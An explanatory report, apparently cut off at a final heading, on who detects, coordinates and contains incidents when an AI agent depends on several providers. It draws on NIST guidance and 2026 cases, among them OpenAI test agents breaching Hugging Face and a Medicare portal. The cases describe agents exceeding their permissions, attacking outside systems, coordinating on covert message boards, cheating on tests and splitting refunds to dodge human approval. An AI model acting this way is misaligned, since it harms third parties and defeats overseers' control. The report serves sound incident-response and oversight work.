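# Incident response when an AI agent fails across several providers: who starts it, who coordinates it and what containment involves

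## The companies behind one AI agent and the stages of incident response

An AI agent combines an AI model with software that lets it take actions, such as calling tools, sending messages or changing records, in pursuit of a goal. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and process insurance claims. Incident response is the organised work of detecting a failure, stopping it, finding its cause, restoring service and informing others. Security teams developed it for computers and networks that their own organisations run. It works less well for commercial agents because they usually depend on parts from several companies, each of which sees only some of what the agent does and can stop only some of it.

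### A refund agent and the companies it depends on

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent platform, a product the retailer bought to run the agent step by step, sends the message to an AI model along with the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools. A model developer trained that model, and a cloud host runs it on its servers. The model first outputs a request to look up the order. The platform forwards the request to a tool provider's order-tracking service, then returns the answer to the model to get the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues distinguish an agent from a simple prompt by this cycle of planning, acting and observing.

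After a few rounds, the model outputs a request to refund the price. The platform sends the request to a payment provider with a credential, a digital key from an identity service that proves the agent may do this. When goods ship straight from a supplier, the refund agent hands the return to the supplier's own agent, which checks the claim and books a collection.

The retailer is the deployer: the organisation that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. The companies that supply the agent's parts are its providers. Anyone whom the agent's actions harm is an affected party, with or without a contract. Products and contracts vary, but the view and the switches normally divide like this:

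| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Calls to the model on its own service; little when a cloud host runs the model | A model version, or a customer's access to it |
| Cloud host | Model calls that cross its servers, and the account behind them | The retailer's account, or the servers that answer its calls |
| Agent platform | Each step: instructions, tool requests and results | The agent's runs |
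| Tool provider | The lookups it receives | The retailer's access to that tool |
| Payment provider | Refund amounts, cards and the retailer's merchant account | Further refunds from that account |
| Identity service | Which credentials the agent obtained, and when | Those credentials, by cancelling them (revocation) |
| Retailer (deployer) | Its instructions, orders and accounts, and the logs that the platform shares | The refund application and its connections |
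| Supplier | The tasks and messages its agent receives | Its own agent |
| Customer or other affected party | The harm | Nothing outside its own systems |

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the company that hosts a model sees only what crosses its API, the interface through which customers send calls to the model. For each call it holds the input, output, time, session and account. It does not see the agent's tools, the software around the model or what happened in the world afterwards. In the refund example, the cloud host holds these records. If the retailer had called the model on the developer's own service, the developer would hold them. An affected party sees the harm, and perhaps a source account or some network traffic, but nothing that leads to a model session. Chocron and colleagues accept that, given enough records and legal process, investigators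 can connect the host's records to the affected party's evidence for any one incident. They worry about the volume of incidents, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations.

Technical standards further limit what each company can see, by design. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, is that tool servers should not read the whole conversation or look into one another. The full history stays with the application that runs the agent. The retailer can see even less of the supplier's agent. The 2025 specification of the A2A Protocol, a standard for exchanges between agents, lets the two agents cooperate without access to each other's memory or tools. The retailer instead gets the items listed by the Agentic AI Foundation: a card describing the other agent, a task number and the states that the task passes through.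 This keeps each company's data private in normal operation, but during an incident the retailer knows that a return is in progress at the supplier and not what the supplier's agent is doing with it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly divides containment measures between deployers and AI providers. Deployers may need to disable applications and cut compromised connections. AI providers may need to revoke access, isolate the servers that run a model, restrict what an agent can do, or restore an earlier version of the model.

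### The stages in NIST SP 800-61

The main US guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 revision described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced the cycle with six functions in the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that incidents have become frequent and that recovery, which once took a day or two, now often takes weeks or months. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which involves setting policy, knowing the organisation's systems and risks, and safeguarding those systems. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Staff apply lessons from each function to the others as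 soon as they learn them.

In a typical response, monitoring tools and analysts first pick out adverse events, meaning events with a negative consequence. When these meet criteria the organisation set beforehand, it declares an incident. This declaration is the trigger, the observation or decision that formally starts a response. Staff then confirm the report, estimate the incident's severity and decide how urgently to act. Nelson and colleagues also suggest naming an incident lead. Containment, which they define as "preventing the expansion of an incident", might mean quarantining a file or disconnecting a machine from the network, and it can begin before anyone knows the cause. Eradication removes whatever would let the incident recur, such as a breached account. Recovery restores systems, for instance from clean backups, and checks that they work normally.

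Each of these steps has an owner inside one organisation. Its leaders may decide whether to shut down a critical service, and its policy states which roles may disconnect or switch off equipment. A large organisation may have several response teams, but Nelson and colleagues want them to form a single coordinated entity. Outside companies appear mostly as contractors, to whom the organisation transfers some of its responsibilities. The contract should then state what they may do on its behalf, including whether they may deactivate a service immediately. Partner organisations facing the same attack share information and are "usually peers without authority over each other". At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described the intended readers as every organisation's own response teams.

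The refund agent's providers work with the retailer but were not hired to respond to its incidents. The payment provider, for example, has a contract with the retailer, but it also has its own response team, its own criteria for declaring an incident and other merchants to protect. If the retailer declares an incident at nine in the morning, the payment provider may see nothing that meets its criteria, while the supplier may have declared one the night before. The NIST stages work for each company separately, but they don't establish which company's declaration takes precedence.

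### Attacks, misuse and failures with no attacker

Nelson and colleagues also had intruders in mind, and all seven of their sample incidents begin with an attacker. The refund agent could suffer an attack such as prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a fraudster might hide text in a photographed receipt that tells the agent to approve the claim. A fraudster could also misuse the agent without planting instructions, by using it as any customer would and sending it a hundred invented stories about broken kettles. Incidents can also happen without a wrongdoer. If the agent is told to settle complaints quickly, it might begin splitting large refunds into small ones, each below the sum that needs a clerk's approval.

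Existing practice works best when an attack causes the failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that security reporting outside AI assumes a malicious actor who exploits a weakness and an operator who suffers for it. Security means protecting the AI system from outsiders, while safety means preventing the system from harming them. When the refund agent fails without being attacked, the retailer can be both the victim and the source of harm to others.

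In *AI Incident Management*, the opening slides of the same NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing incidents into two categories. "AI under attack" covers events in which someone compromises the AI system. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from an AI system's use or failure when nobody has compromised its security. They planned separate guidance for each and asked whether the existing guidance was sufficient. The second category combines cases that responders have to handle differently. They can block a user who misuses the agent, but in a malfunction they have only the agent itself to block, and it is working with valid credentials. Combining the two still makes sense if the main concern is harm to the public.

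These cases are also hard to tell apart while they are happening. An odd run of refunds looks much the same to the payment provider whether a receipt carried hidden instructions (prompt injection) or the agent worked round the limit by itself. Specialists also disagree on how to classify prompt injection. Raunak and Cihon list it as an attack, while Chocron and colleagues, who classify by the deployer's intent, count it among the causes of unintentional harm.

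### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026 three US agencies defined a "control incident", their term for the case with no attacker. The definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and uses "super intelligence" (SI) for what most sources call AI. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures that count are those that set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight, whether explicit or implicit.

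"Nobody" includes attackers, so if an agent acts on a prompt injection, or on a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident can occur in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the refund agent had prepared its split refunds but a clerk had cancelled them before they went out, that would have been a near-miss.

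NIST, following US law, defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate laws or security and acceptable-use policies. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA explain that control incidents come from an AI system, while cybersecurity incidents are defined by their effect on information or a computer system. An event can be both, or it can be a control incident alone, and their examples of the latter include unauthorised financial transactions. Under these definitions, events involving the refund agent can be classified roughly as follows.

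| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a receipt makes the agent send out customer records | No, an attacker instructed it | Yes |
| The agent splits refunds to avoid a clerk's approval | Yes, if the sums are significant | Arguable: no data leaks and no system fails, but it may breach a policy |
| Without instruction, the agent uses a leftover password to read the supplier's stock system | Yes | Yes |
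| The agent applies a badly written refund rule exactly as the retailer wrote it | No | No |

The badly written rule may cost the retailer as much as the split refunds, but a response plan limited to events with one of these official names would not cover it.

Another limit of the definition of a control incident is that it depends on the cause. To know that nobody instructed the agent, someone must read what the model received, and the platform and the cloud host hold those records. The definition is therefore useful for classifying and reporting an incident afterwards, but it gives the people watching refunds go out a poor basis for starting a response. It also refers to "the operator" in the singular, which suits a laboratory that tests its own agent. But the supplier and the payment provider set limits too, and on a plain reading the definition would exclude an agent that kept to the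 retailer's rules while breaking the supplier's.

### One authority, several or none

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how many organisations govern the agents. The category depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. Each organisation still governs its own agents, and none has authority over the whole system. In open environments, there is no central authority, counterparties may be unknown, and distrust is the default.

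Reid and colleagues classify a system by counting agents rather than companies. In a footnote, they treat a deployer and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent. The refund agent is therefore still a case of singular governance, even though the retailer relies on a model developer and a cloud host. Once the supplier's agent is involved, the system is federated if the retailer and the supplier have agreed rules for their exchanges. If a customer's AI browser joins the chat without any such agreement, the refund agent is also working in an open environment, perhaps without the retailer noticing. Reid and colleagues caution that organisations can misclassify their own systems in this way by assuming the other party is human.

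The footnote seems right about who has authority over a system, but it is less help in an emergency because, as it also says, whoever has that authority need not carry out every control directly. The retailer may have the right to stop its agent but still have to phone the cloud host or the payment provider to stop part of it. This is probably the more common difficulty at present. Reid and colleagues concluded from consultations with industry in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. For example, Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but humans still respond on the suppliers' side.

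Whether or not the supplier's agent is involved, the companies around the refund agent face three questions that the NIST stages resolve only for a single organisation. The first is who starts the response, since each company has its own criteria and the first sign of trouble may reach one that cannot stop it. The second is who coordinates the response, since no company can give orders to all the others. The third is whether the incident is contained once the model stops answering, or only once someone has also cancelled the agent's credentials and called back the returns that the supplier's agent has already accepted.

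## Who noticed first in the agent incidents of 2026, and who was told

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no role in the test. Both companies published timelines, which makes this the best documented case of an agent harming an organisation other than the one running it. OpenAI had trained the models, run the agents on its own infrastructure and set their task, which made it the model developer, platform and deployer. It therefore had nearly all the controls that are split among the refund agent's providers. Even so, eight days passed between the first intrusion and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents, and nine before OpenAI knew whom they had harmed.

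The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff from the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared internal server. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI but examined only the agents' behaviour, not the company's response, so the dates of that response come mainly from OpenAI's own account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings.

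### Warnings inside OpenAI before the intrusion

The first sign came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a software package server as a message board where agents left notes for one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the company's incident response in early July still did not know about the message board.

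In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes two further warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised administrator account and added software that could run commands. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI reported the flaw on 6 July to JFrog, which makes the server software, and restarted the tests on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents were on the internet again.

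On 27 June, staff knew which test was responsible and roughly what the agents were doing, but no rule required them to stop it, and they did not open an incident. They opened one on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it accordingly. Staff had seen the message board twice by then, but the people in charge still did not know about it. All this happened in one company with a single chain of command.

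Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these weeks as a period when OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a shorter blog post published the same day that they "should have". The stronger wording seems fair for 27 June.

### How Hugging Face noticed

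On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July they extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers. This was the first confirmed harm to the company itself. That afternoon they began running their own commands on the server. In under 13 hours they went from having access to one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers, and later downloaded four private code repositories.

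Hugging Face's security tools did produce alerts during the attack. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT firm noze's summary of the company's technical report, says that nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, so the signals were not connected in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the eventual detection to a pipeline that uses a language model to sort and correlate security alerts. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", probably Monday the 13th. Staff cut the agents' network access that day, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. The intrusion had lasted nearly two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. Among other repairs, Hugging Face made sure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

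The company followed the usual stages of incident response. It closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It is hard to say how much further the agents would have gone. METR found that a large share of their runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so the attack may already have been slowing when Hugging Face cut it off.

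Hugging Face could not tell who was behind the intrusion. On 16 July it wrote that it did not know which model the attacker used, or whether it ran on a commercial service or the attacker's own machines. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Law enforcement therefore heard of the incident before OpenAI knew it had one. Chocron and colleagues describe affected parties as being in this position.

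Hugging Face reconstructed more of the attack than most affected parties could expect to. In a passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its engineers say they recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They retrieved the agents' own logs from the hijacked application while fighting the intrusion, and matched these against Hugging Face's platform logs. Some of the best evidence was therefore on a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. The two companies' reconstructions still differ in places. Hugging Face's engineers, as summarized by noze, date the agents' first commands on that application to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI's chronology puts the first one at 08:30.

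### Two investigations of the same incident

On 17 July, after reading the public disclosure of the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates this enquiry to 16 July. Hugging Face had already written that the attacker seemed to be built on software for security research, and OpenAI had restarted a large security test nine days before the disclosure. But at the time Hugging Face was investigating a criminal intrusion and OpenAI had closed an incident about a package server, so the connection between the breach and the test was less obvious than it looks in hindsight.

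OpenAI's response began with an alert about its own internal systems, not about Hugging Face. The agents had turned back to those systems after 13 July, and at 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of an underlying server and created another administrator account.

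The companies found the link through stolen credentials. OpenAI's responders found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

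| Date (UTC) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert to the test and lets it run |
| 5–7 July | | Rebuilds the package server and restarts the tests |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract confidential data from a production server | Tests continue |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after staff cut network access | Tests continue |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
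| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | Receives an alert about its internal systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two stolen credentials | Links the two incidents and blocks the test |
| 21 July | | Discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | | Shuts down the remaining versions of the model |

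Containment at OpenAI took much longer than stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Stopping a run was not enough to contain it, because on 19 July one set of agents, from a different internal model, had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier runs had left on the package server. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload that used the main model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It then found one more version, with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

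Other affected parties heard even later. OpenAI (2026) reported in a 28 July update to its public disclosure that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that they had only read data in two of those accounts. At the time of the update, OpenAI was still notifying the owners of affected services, nearly three weeks after the agents had first used an outside company's systems.

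### The models that refused Hugging Face's forensic work

To contain the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work through thousands of encoded commands to find out which credentials the agents had taken. Its responders first sent the commands to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face said such safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic, and a July article in Fortune (2026) also names Anthropic's models.

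The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own servers, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. The model helped them reconstruct in hours what would usually have taken days. It also helped them find more secrets, since a plain search of the logs turned up only a quarter of those that decoding later revealed. If the company had revoked only the credentials from the plain search, most of the others would have kept working.

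Anthropic had no part in the incident, yet its safeguards slowed the response. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but did not conclude that providers should drop such safeguards. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. Such approval helps only if an organisation has it before an incident, and one that has never thought of itself as a target is unlikely to have applied.

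### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flagged signs of cheating or evasion. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in which the incident began. OpenAI now requires them for all training and evaluation where tools are available to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the attack.

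The larger change is that the most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the security, safety and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped if staff had rated the alert as severe and could not show that it was false. The rule would probably have helped on 19 July too, because a pause half an hour after the 12:03 alert would have come two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

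OpenAI is also building tools that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent across the company, and a mechanism to end evaluations when nobody responds to an alert. Its revised response plan will specify who has the authority to stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart, and who coordinates notices to affected parties.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be too optimistic, because the company improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, and a new incident may look different. The estimate also covers only detection, which was not what failed in June.

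### The Medicare portal

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, noticed the Medicare breach at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and took both public and non-public files.

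OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, at an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and spent the next working days confirming that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. At its longest, the delay consisted of 54 days for OpenAI to find the breach, 29 for it to notify Services Australia and nine for the news to reach the prime minister's office and the coordinator.

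Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice of the Medicare breach (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said OpenAI had taken “way too long” (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government made the breach public in late September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems might also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026).

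OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the breach by looking for it and for reporting it through a channel that the agency had set up for reports of weaknesses. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing. But the weakness was still there when Services Australia tested the portal in September. During the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. In July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within about a day of its alert, so it could move quickly when it treated a case as urgent.

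The choice of channel also affected the response. A technician handles reports sent to a vulnerability inbox and checks whether the weakness exists, but a report that another organisation's agent has already broken in and taken files needs someone who can look for further damage and inform ministers. OpenAI's email reported both a weakness and a breach, and the agency first handled it as a possible vulnerability. In the tabled messages, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, which suggests that the two sides had not agreed who would announce it first.

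### Incidents that outside testers and researchers found

OpenAI disclosed two more cases on 4 August, both from organisations that test its models. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began evaluating models from OpenAI and another developer on 25 July. It asked the agents to attack a simulated network and gave them internet access to fetch tools. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

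This is the fastest containment in any of the published cases, and UK AISI, which was running the agents, achieved it alone. It had unusual advantages, since it controlled the machines, employed security specialists and lost little by stopping a test, whereas a retailer that stops its refund agent leaves customers waiting. One of the 19 events would also have been hard for any single developer to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol had picked up an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, and used it to look for a way into the simulated network. OpenAI would hold the records of its own model's calls and the other developer would hold the rest, so only the institute could readily see both sets.

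The other case came from Irregular, a security testing company. A configuration mistake had left its test environment connected to the internet, and the made-up name of a target happened to match a real website. The model attacked the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and arranged for the affected third parties to be told. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. The same month, Anthropic reported breaches similar to OpenAI's, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*.

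One case became public only because outsiders looked for it. OpenAI's agents had used DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, to swap tips on cheating in their tests. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts there and published a report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity, according to a September article in Fortune (2026).

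In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI wrote that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, largely as a research matter to report in research publications. With Hugging Face, where misalignment had harmed another company's security, it followed a conventional plan for security incidents. The agents behaved similarly in the two cases, as both groups turned a website or server into a message board in order to cheat. OpenAI's classification affected who was told, because a security incident requires someone to contact the affected party, while a research finding can wait for the next paper. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour and argued that the industry has no standard for it.

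### The delays compared

In the table below, the delay to detection runs from the first known harm, or from the start of the test if nobody has published a more exact time. The delay to notice runs from detection until the organisation that ran the agents told someone outside it.

| Case | Who noticed | Delay to detection | Delay to notice | Who stopped the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2½ days at Hugging Face; 8 days at OpenAI | About 1 day, to Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut their access; OpenAI ended the runs 6 days later |
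| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days, to Services Australia | Nobody intervened at the time, as far as the published record shows |
| UK AISI test | UK AISI | At most 3 days | 6 days, to OpenAI | UK AISI, in about an hour |
| Irregular test | Irregular | Not published | Not published; OpenAI heard on 29 July | Irregular paused the tests |
| DSEwiki | Outside researchers made it public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

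Organisations noticed sooner when the odd behaviour was on their own machines. Hugging Face and UK AISI noticed within three days, and damage to its own systems finally alerted OpenAI in July. The Medicare portal was an exception. Services Australia didn't notice the intruder on its own server for twelve weeks, so owning the machine seems to help only when someone is watching it.

In the cases in the table, no message from one organisation stopped an agent that was still running at another. The closest case was Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July, which OpenAI's staff read while the responsible agents were still active on OpenAI's servers. Hugging Face could not warn the agents' operator directly because it did not know whose agents they were.

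### Incidents in customers' own use

All the cases in the table arose from a developer's own runs or from an outside evaluation, often with safeguards reduced on purpose, so they are a poor guide to how often commercial agents fail. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily its models would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and on only one test, but a reduction is plausible.

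The cases are also a poor guide to how a response would go among several providers. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, revoke their credentials and withdraw the model without asking anyone's permission. The retailer with the refund agent can't fully do any of these things by itself, so containment would probably take longer. Detection could be slower too, because the retailer's records are scattered across its providers. But it could also be faster, because the retailer's customers and accountants look at the results every day and complain when refunds go wrong, whereas nobody was waiting for the output of the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

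The public record of agent incidents in real use is small, and most of it comes from model developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, and METR judges that most of them happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, are the source for 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post is the source for the other three. METR warns that the published details are often very limited. Companies supplied two more cases on condition of anonymity. A deployer that stopped its own agent and told nobody would not appear in such a list, so deployers may notice and contain more failures than the record shows.

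The closest published case to a failure in a customer's hands dates from the same weekend as the attack on Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, collects reports from several software developers whose agents had deleted files and entire working databases without permission. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The developers noticed first, because their data was gone, and by then there was little left to contain. Stopping the model would prevent another deletion, but restoring a database requires a copy, which may be held by a hosting company that has seen no sign of an incident. To the host, a deletion by an agent with valid credentials looks like an ordinary deletion by the customer.

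## The case for the deploying organisation leading the response

The retailer with the refund agent can recognise a failure that looks normal to its providers, just as the developers were the first to notice that their coding agents had deleted their databases. Suppose the retailer requires a clerk to approve any refund above £100, and the agent pays out £240 in three parts of £80. The payment provider sees three ordinary refunds, because only the retailer knows about the limit.

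This knowledge is the main argument for letting the deployer lead. The deployer also chose the agent's task, tools and permissions, so it can usually stop the agent without asking anyone, as UK AISI did in July. It can also judge how much disruption a stop would cause. The retailer knows whether its clerks could process a day's refunds by hand. The model developer and the cloud host could not tell this from their own records.

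### The deployer's duties to its customers

Consumer law gives the deployer a further reason to act. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority mentions refunds as a typical use of agents. It says a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or provides the agent. The authorities can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate customers.

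A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), a post by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), attributes the outcome to the fact that nobody at the company was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise.

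Legal responsibility gives a deployer a reason to respond quickly, but not the means. It may even make some deployers slower to admit that an incident has begun. A United Nations model law on automated contracting attributes an automated system's actions to whoever uses the system, unless the parties agree otherwise. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) raises the concern that users could therefore bear a disproportionate share of the responsibility, including for events they could not control. If so, the retailer's liability for a failure is weak evidence that it can manage one.

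### Five layers and one accountable party for each component

The most detailed attempt to divide these responsibilities is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which the coalition approved in May. Its contributors include Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM. Several of these companies sell models or platforms, so they have an interest in how much responsibility falls to the customer, although the framework also gives model providers duties.

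CoSAI breaks an AI system into components and sorts them into five layers. Applied to the refund agent, the layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | What it covers | Who mainly answers for it in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, legal duties, staff training | The retailer |
| AI Information | Which data the agent may read, pass on or keep | The retailer |
| AI Application | The refund application, its safeguards and its connections to tools | Whoever built the application, with support from the agent platform |
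| AI Platform | Servers, access controls and the software that runs the model | The cloud host, and the agent platform for the part it runs |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and known weaknesses of the model | The model developer |

The main rule of CoSAI's framework is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, as distinct from the parties responsible for doing the work. For example, the application developer is responsible for building a way for humans to override an agent, while the organisation using the agent is accountable for the policy on when to override it and for training staff to do so.

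Companies and people fill eight roles: agentic platform provider, application developer, data provider, AI system user, AI system governance, model provider, model serving, and AI platform provider. One company can fill several roles. The retailer fills the governance role, its clerks are users, and it is also the application developer if its own staff connected the model to the refund system.

The governance role comes closest to putting the deployer in charge. Whoever fills it must ensure that incident response plans exist, assign accountability across all the layers, and review each incident afterwards. The AI platform provider must notify customers of incidents on its platform and set time limits for its part of a response. This division of duties fits a response in which the retailer leads and the host supports it. But the governance duties cover planning and review, and CoSAI does not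 say that the same party directs the other companies during an incident.

The rule of one accountable party also weakens as agents become more autonomous. CoSAI grades autonomy from level 0, where the system only provides information, to level 5, where an agent makes decisions across several domains and humans review them afterwards. At levels 4 and 5, where humans oversee the agent least, the agentic platform provider and the application developer share accountability for its behaviour. The refund agent is probably at level 4, since it settles ordinary claims alone and a clerk sees only the exceptions. The organisation using it remains accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the policy on stopping it.

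### CoSAI's example of a chatbot that leaks personal data

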